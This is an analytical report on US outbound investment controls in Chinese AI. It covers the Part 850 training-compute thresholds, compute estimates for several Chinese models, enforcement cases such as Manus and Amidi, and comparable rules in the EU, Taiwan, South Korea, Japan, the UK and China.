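Utilisation affects the cost of a run more than the choice of price does. At the lower price, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $38 million at 20 per cent utilisation and about $13 million at 60 per cent, the two ends of the usual range.

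Prices inside China can differ. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a provider in eastern China was asking about 14.58 yuan per chip-hour on a five-year contract, but no customer had signed yet. At that price, 10²⁵ operations would cost about 101 million yuan, or $14 million at seven yuan to the dollar.

A very young company could therefore reach the notice threshold, since a start-up that raises $1 million could pay for several training runs at that level. A run at the ban threshold costs much more, but one venture capital round can still cover it. Because these figures cover only the final run, an investor can't infer a company's tier from the size of the deal.

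### Where Chinese models fall

Several Chinese developers publish their models' parameter counts and the number of training tokens in technical reports or release notes. The formula of six operations per active parameter per token uses these figures to estimate training compute.

| Model and developer | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Tier by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
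| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Notice |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Notice |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Notice |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI, February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Notice |

At the speed assumed above, 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations should take about 2.3 million chip-hours. In its technical report, DeepSeek put this stage at 2.66 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. The two figures differ by about 17 per cent, which is close for an estimate of this kind.

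All four models are at least thirty times above the notice threshold, so an investor can tell that it applies without precise figures. None of the estimates reaches the ban threshold, but GLM-5's is close enough that the true figure could exceed it. Estimates can be off by a factor of two, and the formula covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

The ban was meant to cover the most worrying Chinese models, but training DeepSeek-V3 took only a third of the operations needed to trigger it. V3 and its successors drew worldwide attention because they performed nearly as well as leading American models. Several commenters wanted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would have excluded all four models because it is at least fourteen times what any of them used. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered them all.

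Four models with published figures are not a representative sample, and a company that discloses less may have used more compute. Alibaba said that its larger Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, had over a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ operations if more than about 46 billion of those parameters were active for each token, but Alibaba didn't publish that number, so outsiders cannot check.

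Training compute also does not always determine how the rule treats an investment. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, so an investment in the company that would otherwise be notifiable is prohibited. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so an American can usually buy them under the exception for listed securities, regardless of how much compute Alibaba used to train its models.

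### What the number leaves open

Before the final rule, the U.S. Treasury Department saw that training compute might miss some capable models. In June 2024 it asked whether the definition should account for specialised models trained on unusually good data, models with removable safety features, and techniques that improve a model's results without much more training. The final rule changed the meaning of "develop" in response to comments, but its thresholds do not adjust for any of these. The department said it had considered other measures of capability and chosen training compute to be consistent with the 2023 order.

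#### Reinforcement learning and distillation

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and further training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek used this method to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that this extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 had taken. At the speed assumed above, that is about 2 × 10²³ operations, so R1 was barely closer to the ban threshold than V3 despite being much better at reasoning.

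The phrase "trained using" most naturally includes this later training, but it is less clear whether it includes the operations used to generate the attempts. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so generation could make up a quarter of the total for this stage, or more if the developer discards most attempts. The European Commission's guidelines count the operations used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, but Part 850 does not address the question.

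Distillation raises a similar problem, because a developer can transfer some of a large "teacher" model's ability to a small "student" model with little compute by training the student on the teacher's answers. A student with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 4 × 10²² operations. That is below the notice threshold even if training the teacher took 10²⁶ operations, unless some of the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total.

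#### Building on another company's model

The final rule treats a "substantive modification" of someone else's model as development. The U.S. Treasury Department gives the examples of improving a model's performance, adapting it to a new purpose and removing its safeguards. Routine maintenance does not count. A company may customise or fine-tune a model strictly for its own non-commercial use without triggering the rule, unless the use is for military, intelligence or surveillance purposes, or for forensics, penetration testing or robotics.

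A Shanghai start-up might fine-tune Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 400 million tokens of legal text and sell the result to law firms. The fine-tuning would take about 10²¹ operations, far below either threshold, but Meta had already used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train the model. If the total includes Meta's training, Americans may not invest in the start-up. Neither compute test applies if only the start-up's own work counts.

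The regulation does not directly specify whether the compute used to train an original model counts toward the threshold for a fine-tuned version. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) treats each version or adaptation of a system as a separate system when an investor applies the end-use tests, but gives no method for counting its compute. However, the exemption for internal fine-tuning expressly covers the compute thresholds as well as the end-use tests. Fine-tuning on its own almost never takes 10²⁵ operations, so an exemption from that threshold would have little purpose unless the original model's training counted. This supports counting the original training, which would bring many ordinary software companies that adapt and sell large open models under the rule.

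#### Compute spent when the model runs

The thresholds do not count compute used for inference. A model can often improve its answer by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. With DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or three minutes on one chip. This is a tiny fraction of the compute used for training, but it may be enough to solve a problem the model failed to solve on its first attempt. A company with modest training runs and a very large budget for inference could therefore deploy more capable systems than its tier suggests.

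The thresholds apply to each model separately, not to a developer's total training compute. A developer that trains ten models with 5 × 10²⁴ operations each stays in the notice tier, but one that trains a single model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations falls in the prohibited tier.

### How an investor could learn the figure

Part 850 calls for a reasonable and diligent inquiry, and an investor checking training compute has to start by asking the company. The investor can estimate compute from each model's active parameters and training tokens, including later stages of training and any model it builds on. The number and type of chips and the hours they ran, requested separately, give a second estimate. If the two estimates differ by much more than a factor of two, the company has probably left something out or counted the wrong parameters. The U.S. Treasury Department lists evasive answers and a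 refusal to give contractual assurances among the warning signs it will consider.

Bills for computing time can set an upper limit on how much compute a company has used for training. An H100 running at its 8-bit peak performs about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so reaching the ban threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes at least 1.4 million chip-hours, worth about $3.8 million at the October transaction price. If a start-up's complete accounts show that it has used only a million H100-hours, it has not itself trained a model above the threshold. A bill for 10 million hours doesn't prove that a company has trained such a model, because the hours may reflect customer traffic. A low total is reliable only if the accounts cover all the computing the company has used, including chips that an affiliate owns and free cloud credits.

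The U.S. Treasury Department says that the rule can also cover a deal from the start if the investor knew it was highly probable that the company would later move into a listed activity. A venture fund that reads a proposal to spend the fund's money on a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations could hardly rely on the small size of the company's existing models.

### The case for a number and the case against

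The best argument for a compute threshold is that it is easier to administer than the alternatives. Intended use depends on a company's state of mind and can change after the investor has paid. Performance tests measure capability more directly, but they go out of date, and a developer can prepare a model for them. A developer can calculate the number of computing operations before training begins. One commenter told the U.S. Treasury Department that a compute threshold, despite its limitations, was easier to administer than other criteria.

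A threshold also keeps most of the AI industry outside the rule. The U.S. Treasury Department considered covering every technology in the sector and concluded that doing so would have a much greater economic cost. Small medical or agricultural models usually stay below 10²³ operations, so the rule does not cover investments in them unless one of the end-use tests applies.

However, the operation count measures the computation used in training, and the computation needed for a given result keeps changing. The comparison between V3 and R1 shows how much a developer can gain after pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage. A sharp limit also encourages avoidance, since a company that wants American money can stop training at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and put the rest of its budget into better data or inference. In October 2026 the Treasury itself proposed abolishing the thresholds. Holland & Knight's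 *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) reports that the Treasury did so because no single measure can now distinguish advanced models. National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* says this is partly because developers also improve models with synthetic data and new post-training methods.

These objections matter more for the ban than for the notice requirement. If the 10²³ threshold for notice is too low, investors have to file unnecessary forms, which the U.S. Treasury Department expected to take 50 to 90 hours each, and officials receive information about harmless companies. If the 10²⁵ threshold for the ban is wrong, it either blocks legitimate investments or allows investments in developers whose models are as capable as those the ban was written for. Published figures for Chinese models suggest that the second error was more likely in 2025, when some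 of the country's best-known systems were well below the threshold.

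## The rule in force, 2025 to 2026: notifications, enforcement and effects on investment

Investors sent the US Treasury about 100 notifications under Part 850 between January 2025 and October 2026, according to the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), its proposed replacement for that rule. Over the same period the Treasury announced one penalty, for an unreported investment of $92,478. It also asked questions about a much larger deal but has not announced any finding.

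### The notifications

The hundred notices filed in 21 months, just under five a month, came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. They all concerned semiconductors or AI, because the rule has no notice tier for quantum technology. The total does not separate the two industries or show how much money was involved. The number of companies may be well below a hundred, since every new funding round needs its own notice.

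The total is also a poor measure of compliance, because it would be low if few Americans still invested in these industries, if investors avoided doubtful deals, or if they made those deals without filing. The US Treasury says officials have monitored unreported or potentially prohibited investments, but does not say how many.

In spring 2025, Laura Black, a White & Case lawyer who used to work at CFIUS, confirmed that officials were sending some investors comments and questions about their filings, much as CFIUS does (Torres Trade Law, *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors*, 2025).

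The Treasury has also published answers to more than 50 questions about the rule, some of which changed its reach. *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) describes the answers about listed companies published in December 2025. In some countries, anyone who holds about 5 per cent of a company's shares may nominate directors. The Treasury had suggested in 2024 that this right could disqualify an investor from the exception for listed shares, even if the investor never used it. It withdrew that guidance, so a right to nominate directors no longer affects the exception if all similar shareholders have it, although a right to appoint one still does. The new answers also confirm that American banks may hold shares temporarily while they help a company go public, which earlier guidance had left unclear. Both changes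 make it easier for American money to reach listed Chinese companies, which are often the ones that can afford the most chips.

### Staff and budget

Roll Call (2023) reports that the US Treasury expected to need $10 million in fiscal 2023 to set up an outbound programme, including $6.5 million for computer systems, $2.5 million for staff and $250,000 for data and subscriptions. The Treasury spent about $7.7 million on the programme's computer systems in fiscal 2025, according to its *FY 2027 Departmental Offices Salaries and Expenses Summary of Capital Investments* (2026).

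The COINS Act, which put the programme into statute in December 2025, authorises far more: $150 million for each of two fiscal years. That is a ceiling, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. Clifford Chance (2025) took the authorisation as a sign that the Treasury would have significant resources, but Egan and colleagues put the Treasury's actual request for the programme at less than $10 million, with authority to hire seven people. The fiscal 2026 budget includes a larger figure, $23.3 million and 26 posts, but this covers several kinds of work that the Treasury groups together, including outbound investment.

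These sums matter because nobody reviews deals in advance. If an investor does not file, officials learn of the deal only by looking for it or hearing about it from someone else, and both take staff and data.

### Benchmark and Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as planning a trip or sorting job applications with little human input. Butterfly Effect, a company founded in Beijing in 2022, launched it in March 2025. The company's early investors included the Chinese technology company Tencent and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital. In April 2025 Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company. Torres Trade Law reports that by May the Treasury had contacted Benchmark about the deal.

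The news outlet Semafor, which disclosed the inquiry, reported that Benchmark's lawyers had cleared the investment because Manus relied on other companies' models and its parent was a Cayman Islands company. The second reason is weak by itself, since a company's headquarters, main business and owners also count under Part 850. In May 2025 Torres Trade Law still placed Manus's headquarters in Beijing.

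The first reason is harder to assess. Ji Yichao, Manus's chief scientist, had said that Manus used Anthropic's Claude and fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Using Claude as a customer does not count as developing it, but substantially modifying Qwen could. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models, then the current open versions, on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the parameter formula, even the version with 7 billion parameters took about 8 × 10²³ operations, and the largest, with 72 billion, took about 8 × 10²⁴. If Alibaba's training counts towards a fine-tuned model, which Part 850 leaves unclear, Benchmark's investment was notifiable but not prohibited on compute grounds. If only Manus's own training counts, the compute was probably below both thresholds.

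Manus then moved its operations from China to Singapore, dismissed most of its Chinese staff, kept the core engineers and stopped serving Chinese users. The law firm Withers thinks the company very likely also transferred its intellectual property to Singaporean entities. Possible motives for the move, according to Fortune (2026), were American scrutiny of its funding and access to advanced Nvidia chips that export controls keep out of China. If chip access played a part, an investment rule meant to slow Chinese AI may have helped push a Chinese-founded company to a place where it could get more compute.

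Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* says the Treasury struggled to justify its review once Manus had moved. The move should have mattered little legally, because the rule applies based on what an investor knew about a company when the deal closed, and Fortune reports that the funding came before the move. Manus's offshore parent and its use of other developers' models look like greater obstacles to justifying the review. The Treasury has not announced a finding against Benchmark. WilmerHale's *Treasury Issues First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) describes the Amidi penalty of October 2026 as the first publicly known enforcement action under the rule.

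#### The Chinese response

On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it had bought Manus for a reported sum of about $2 billion. It said that no Chinese owners would remain and that it would close the rest of Manus's business in China. An American buyer that removes all Chinese ownership can usually rely on one of Part 850's exceptions, so the American rule was not an obvious barrier to the sale.

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's acquisition of Manus complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. In March officials called the two Manus founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, prohibited the acquisition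 and ordered the parties to reverse it. By then Meta had integrated Manus into its operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

Reversing the sale took four months. In June The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that the early backers HSG, Tencent and ZhenFund were taking part in a planned $2 billion buyback, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August Manus told users to save their data while it separated from Meta. Manus resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante* (2026) calls this the unprecedented dismantling of a completed AI deal. Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* reported that Tencent was in talks to become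 the largest shareholder.

Beijing therefore did more than Washington to separate American capital from Manus. The Treasury's questions came after Benchmark had invested, and they did not stop Meta from buying the company eight months later. A dataset of American investment in Chinese AI might record Meta's withdrawal as a drop in 2026, but Part 850 did not cause it.

### The first penalty

On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund invested about $92,478 in Shanghai Qiongche Intelligent Technology, known as Noematrix, which develops AI for robots. The fund was a subsidiary of the American company Amidi, which also owns Plug and Play Tech Center, a Silicon Valley investor in technology startups. Because Amidi controlled the fund, it had to notify the Treasury within 30 days, but it did not. The Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 in July 2026 and announced the penalty on 7 October.

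The investment itself was apparently legal. The announcement does not name the clause that made the investment notifiable, but Legal 500's *Treasury’s First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) points to the clause on AI systems intended by a company for controlling robots. This is the most likely explanation, so the case probably did not depend on training compute. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour, the whole investment would have bought about 34,000 hours, roughly half the number needed to reach the notice threshold of 10²³ operations.

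#### How the Treasury found it

Officials said only that they identified the deal through "regular and ongoing compliance and market monitoring efforts". According to National Law Review's summary, the Treasury's enforcement guidance allows officials to use public information, tips, subpoenas, and material from other agencies and from people who file notices. The Treasury runs a tips line.

An investment like this one leaves public traces. Chinese company registers record shareholders, and start-ups often announce who has funded them. Anyone who saw the fund's name could have connected it to a well-known American group. Other small deals would be harder to find, such as an individual's investment through a nominee or a convertible loan that does not yet appear in a share register. The case shows that officials can find a deal worth less than $100,000 made entirely inside China, but it does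 not show how many similar deals they miss.

The current rule has no minimum investment size for notification. The $50,000 minimum that the Treasury proposed in October 2026 would not have exempted Amidi's investment, which was nearly twice that amount.

#### The size of the fine

The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program*. Twice the value of this deal was $184,956, so the maximum was $377,700, and the fine was a little over half that amount. For a $10 million investment, the maximum would be $20 million.

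The fixed sum gives the rule force over small deals. If a notice takes 70 hours, the middle of the Treasury's estimate, at $400 an hour, it costs $28,000, or about 30 per cent of what Amidi's fund invested. An investor who cared only about money and expected a $200,000 fine if caught would file only if the chance of being caught was above 14 per cent. If the fine were limited to twice the investment, that threshold would be 15 per cent for Amidi's fund and 70 per cent for a $20,000 investment. Real investors also have to consider their reputation and their future dealings with the Treasury, so these percentages probably understate the incentive to comply.

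The Treasury has not explained how it arrived at $200,000. Its guidance lists factors such as harm to national security, negligence or intent, concealment, cooperation, the company's compliance procedures and whether it reported the violation itself. National Law Review notes that the announcement does not identify which factors counted for or against Amidi. Until there are more cases, investors cannot tell whether a first-time failure to report a small, permitted deal will normally cost this much.

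### American investment before the rule

The usual baseline comes from *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), a study by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used Crunchbase, a commercial database of funding rounds, to identify 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. In total, 167 American investors took part in 401 of these deals, or about 17 per cent. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, which was 37 per cent of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in total.

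The $40.2 billion is the full value of every round in which at least one American investor took part, because the database rarely shows how much each investor contributed. If an American fund puts $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. The American share was therefore less than 37 per cent, possibly much less.

CSET's 401 deals average 4.8 a month, almost the same rate at which investors filed notices after January 2025. This similarity does not show that investment continued unchanged, because the two counts cover different deals. The notices include semiconductor deals but exclude banned deals and deals in AI companies that fall outside the rule's tests. CSET counted deals in any Chinese company it classified as working on AI.

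Other data show a steep fall before Part 850 existed. American firms' venture investment in China, across all industries, dropped from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook data that Reuters reported in August 2023. Stanford University's *AI Index* tracks private investment in Chinese AI companies from investors of every nationality. Successive editions put this investment at $17.2 billion in 2021, $13.4 billion in 2022, $7.8 billion in 2023 and $9.3 billion in 2024. The figures are not perfectly comparable because the index revises its methods, but the low point came more than a year before the rule took effect.

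China's own policies explain part of the fall. In July 2021 Chinese regulators began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and later rules on data and overseas listings made it harder for foreign backers to sell their stakes. Lockdowns in 2022 hurt the economy. American interest rates also rose sharply that year, which reduced venture investment in many countries.

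American politics also contributed to the decline before the rule took effect. Sequoia said in June 2023 that it would separate from its Chinese business, and GGV Capital, the most active American investor in the CSET data, announced a similar split that September. Biden signed the outbound order between the two announcements, but Congress had been debating such controls for two years, so some investors may have left because they expected restrictions. Comparing 2024 with 2025 would miss any such early exits, while attributing the whole decline since 2021 to the rule would greatly exaggerate its effect.

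### Whether the rule changed investment

The timing of the rule makes its effect hard to measure. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, eighteen days after Part 850 took effect, and the model made investors much more interested in Chinese AI. Any rise in American investment that year might have been larger without the rule, and tariffs, the earlier departure of the large venture firms or Chinese restrictions could explain any fall.

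A study could address some of these problems by comparing Chinese start-ups in listed activities with similar ones outside them, before and after the rule. It would need data on how much each investor put into each round, and it would have to start well before August 2023 to capture investors who left early. Even then, DeepSeek's success would hide some of any loss of investment, because it would have helped AI companies more than start-ups in most other industries. No such study of Part 850 appears to exist yet.

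Egan and colleagues, lawyers who advise investors, wrote in January 2026 that they did not expect the COINS Act to have a major impact on American outbound investment, although it could increase the cost of checking deals. Their forecast is weak evidence about the original rule because it concerns the new statute, and they made it nine months before the Treasury published a much broader proposal than many had expected.

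Part 850 probably stopped some deals. A fund that wants to buy unlisted shares in a Chinese military AI company now faces a clear ban, and the Amidi fine gives small investors a reason to invest elsewhere. But most of the decline in investment came before the rule, and Chinese or other foreign investors may replace Americans who withdraw.

### Whether less American capital meant less compute

There is even less evidence for the last step, that lost capital leads to fewer chips. Several of the largest users of compute in China do not depend on American venture capital. DeepSeek trained V3 with money from its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both companies, said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud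 computing and AI infrastructure over three years. That is almost $18 billion a year, nearly twice Stanford's count of all private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2024.

For a start-up without a wealthy parent company, another investor might well mean more training compute. 01.AI, a Beijing company founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, gave up training very large models around the start of 2025, and Lee said that only big technology companies could afford to continue. But Part 850 was only just taking effect at the time, and nothing connects the decision to American investors in particular.

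Manus shows that a company's funding can have little relation to how much model training it does, even when an American invests. At $2.74 per chip-hour, its $75 million round could have paid for about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the ban threshold, but the company built its product largely on models that others had trained.

Measuring the effect on compute would require data on the chips each company bought or rented before and after it lost an American investor. Part 850's notices cannot provide this data, because investors may file them before the company has spent the money, and an American who decides against investing files nothing.

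## Outbound investment controls in Europe, East Asia and China

A Chinese AI developer that loses an American investor can still buy chips if another investor provides the money. The new investor may be Chinese, or may come from a country that shares American worries about Chinese technology but has no rule like Part 850. The EU has asked its member states to collect information on outbound investment, Taiwan requires approval for investment in mainland China, and South Korea controls transfers of technology more than money. China has its own controls on foreign ownership of its AI companies and on moving them abroad.

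### The European Union

In the non-binding *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63* (2025), the European Commission asked member states to review their investors' deals outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. An expert group set up in July 2023 had found that member states did not systematically collect data on individual deals, so the Commission could not tell how much sensitive technology was leaving through investment.

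The review covers new and ongoing deals, those completed since 1 January 2021, and earlier ones that cause particular concern. For each deal, governments should record the parties and their ultimate owners, the approximate value, the voting rights and the technologies involved. They should also record any agreements on joint research, licences or the movement of key staff. Each government decides whether investors must provide this information or may volunteer it.

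The European Commission's definition of venture capital uses the American idea of intangible benefits. The Commission's review excludes bank lending, payment services and small stakes held only for a financial return, so a loan to buy chips falls outside it, as it does under Part 850. The review also covers some contractual transfers of know-how and intellectual property. If a Dutch company transfers the know-how needed to run a chip production line to a foreign partner, the deal can fall within the review even if neither company buys shares in the other.

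For AI, the review covers generative systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and, whatever their training compute, those trained largely on biological data or designed for biotechnology, space or defence. It has no lower tier like the American notice threshold. The review applies to investments in every country outside the EU, although governments may concentrate on the riskiest ones. In principle, the compute clause therefore covers a European company's purchase of a controlling stake in an American AI laboratory.

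Member states had to report on their progress by 15 July 2025 and submit full reports by 30 June 2026. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) says they sent the interim reports on time, but calls progress towards EU-level screening gradual because investment policy is still mainly a national responsibility. As of late 2026, the Commission appears not to have published the findings or proposed binding outbound controls. The EU has moved faster on inbound investment. Its updated rules require every member state to screen it, according to the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026).

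### Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

Taiwan has the strictest of these four systems. Taiwanese investors need the economics ministry's approval to invest in mainland China, whatever the industry, although for investments of up to $1 million they can instead file a declaration within six months afterwards. Since 2015, a further rule has allowed Taiwanese companies to build 300-millimetre wafer plants in China only if the manufacturing process is at least one generation behind what they use at home. TSMC obtained approval on these terms in 2016 for a $3 billion plant in Nanjing.

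Mainland China's share of Taiwan's approved outward investment fell from more than 80 per cent in 2010 to less than 10 per cent in 2024. Taiwan required approval throughout this period, so higher Chinese wages, American tariffs and political tension probably explain more of the decline than the approval system does.

South Korean investors report direct investments abroad to a bank that handles their foreign exchange. The main security check applies to "national core technologies", a government list that includes advanced memory chips. A company that wants to transfer a listed technology abroad needs approval if the state helped pay for its development, and otherwise must usually notify the government in advance. A separate law on strategic industries requires approval for some of the most advanced chip technologies regardless of who funded them. These rules can delay an investment that depends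 on the technology. In 2017, LG Display waited about five months for permission to use its display technology in a new plant in Guangzhou. A Korean fund that only buys shares in a Chinese AI start-up does not transfer any listed technology.

Japan requires investors to give notice before investing abroad in a few industries, such as arms and leather goods, but not in AI or chips. For most other large investments, they only have to report afterwards. Since December 2024, Japanese companies have also had to tell the economy ministry before transferring certain manufacturing techniques abroad, including some for electronic components.

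The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 mainly covers purchases of British companies and assets. Buyers need approval before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that works in certain fields in the UK, including AI, computing hardware and quantum technology. Ministers can also examine some outward investments, but the act would not normally cover a London fund's purchase of 4 per cent of a Shanghai start-up. In July 2022 the government used the act to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.

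### China's controls on foreign owners

China has reviewed foreign investment on security grounds under its current rules since 2021. Investors must file before closing if they will gain control of, or significant influence over, a company in fields that include key technologies and important internet services. Officials then have 15 working days to decide whether to open a review, 30 for an ordinary review and 60 or more for an in-depth one. According to Mondaq's *First Public Blocking Of Foreign Acquisition On Economic Security Ground* (2026), most foreign investors saw little benefit in filing because the rules set no specific penalty for not filing. In April 2026, China issued its first public prohibition under these rules, ordering the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, which showed that investors who skip the filing could have their entire deal reversed.

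Officials may also have discouraged much smaller investments. That same month, Bloomberg reported that regulators had told several companies, including the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to refuse American money in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*. The National Development and Reform Commission denied in May that it had ever required technology companies to reject foreign investment, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment, NDRC says*, and no published rule confirms or rules out such a requirement.

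Chinese start-ups often raise foreign money through a holding company registered in a place such as the Cayman Islands, a structure known as a "red chip". The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young ‘red-chip’ firms from listing outside mainland China* reported in November 2026 that the securities regulator had told law firms that red-chip companies founded since new listing rules were introduced in 2023 must re-register in China before they can list abroad. Re-registering takes six to twelve months and could make it harder to raise foreign capital, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*.

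### China's controls on moving companies and technology

China's first national regulation devoted to outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers individuals in China as well as companies, so a founder who sets up a business abroad can fall under it. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains that investors may not get around technology export controls by relocating engineers, giving technical guidance across borders or training people overseas. Part 850 has no equivalent, since it does not cover help given without an investment. Chinese officials can review investments that may affect national security and order investors to sell what they have already bought. The regulation does not yet specify which industries the review will cover (Freshfields, 2026).

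On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted and prohibited technology exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the draft, which would require a licence to export the core technology of a model, such as its weights and source code, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
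- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ for the largest. Four models had passed 2 trillion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a mixture-of-experts model whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. By the parameter formula, the Alibaba model would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 175 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. The parameter test therefore covers large models that the compute test would miss, although a developer could avoid it by building a model slightly below the parameter limit.

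The draft also covers technology for connecting and managing clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, but not the purchase of the chips. It offers automatic approval for some exports by Chinese companies that build and operate their own data centres abroad. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet without an export licence, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export. Technology that is already public, including through open-source release, would be exempt.

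Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. A change of ownership or control from a Chinese to a foreign party also requires registration, so officials would now learn of a takeover like Meta's through export rules as well. ChinaTalk suggests the government wants better data before it decides what to license.

### The rules side by side

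| Jurisdiction | Who must act | Approval or notice | Before or after the deal | Technologies | Compute measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Part 850 | US investors | Ban or notice | Notice within 30 days after | Chips, AI, quantum | 10²³ for notice; 10²⁵ for a ban, or 10²⁴ for biological models |
| European Union | Member states; investors if national rules require it | Non-binding review | Both, back to 2021 | Chips, AI, quantum | 10²⁵ for generative AI |
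| Taiwan | Investors in mainland China | Approval | Before; small deals after | All industries; extra limits on chip plants | None |
| South Korea | Companies transferring listed technology | Approval or notice | Before | Advanced chips and other listed technologies | None |
| Japan | Investors abroad | Notice | Before in a few industries, otherwise after | No special investment rule for AI or chips | None |
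| United Kingdom | Mainly buyers of British companies | Approval | Before | AI, computing hardware, quantum and others | None |
| China, foreign investment | Foreign investors gaining control or influence | Approval | Before | Key technologies, important internet services and others | None |
| China, technology exports | Exporters, including parties to some takeovers | Registration now; licence or ban under the draft | Before | AI models, agents, chip design, cluster technology and others | 10²⁶ for models; clusters above 10,000 chips (draft) |

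The American and Chinese rules restrict different deals. Part 850 can stop an American fund from buying a few per cent of a Chinese developer but usually lets an American company buy out all the Chinese owners. China's security review targets the buyout, because that is when a foreign company gains control of the technology. A Chinese start-up that wants American money early on and an American buyer later may therefore face American restrictions on the investment and Chinese restrictions on the sale.

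### Whether other investors replace American money

Critics of outbound controls argue that a promising Chinese company will find another investor. *Proposed US investment curbs slammed* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online, quotes business leaders who said that American restrictions would not reduce the appeal of China's market.

Zhipu's fundraising supports the critics' argument. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, invested in the company in 2024. In March 2025, two months after Zhipu joined the Entity List, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu provided about 1.8 billion yuan (some $250 million) in total. At the H100 rental price of October 2026, that sum would pay for about 13 training runs at the American ban threshold, if Zhipu could get the chips. In January 2026 Zhipu raised more than HK$4 billion by listing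 in Hong Kong. MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, listed there the next day with early commitments from the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and South Korea's Mirae Asset. These deals show that money was available from all the sources the critics mention, though they do not prove that each new investor replaced an American one.

A Hong Kong listing can also reopen a company to American investors, because Part 850 usually lets them buy listed shares. Companies across all industries raised HK$404 billion there in the first ten months of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times.

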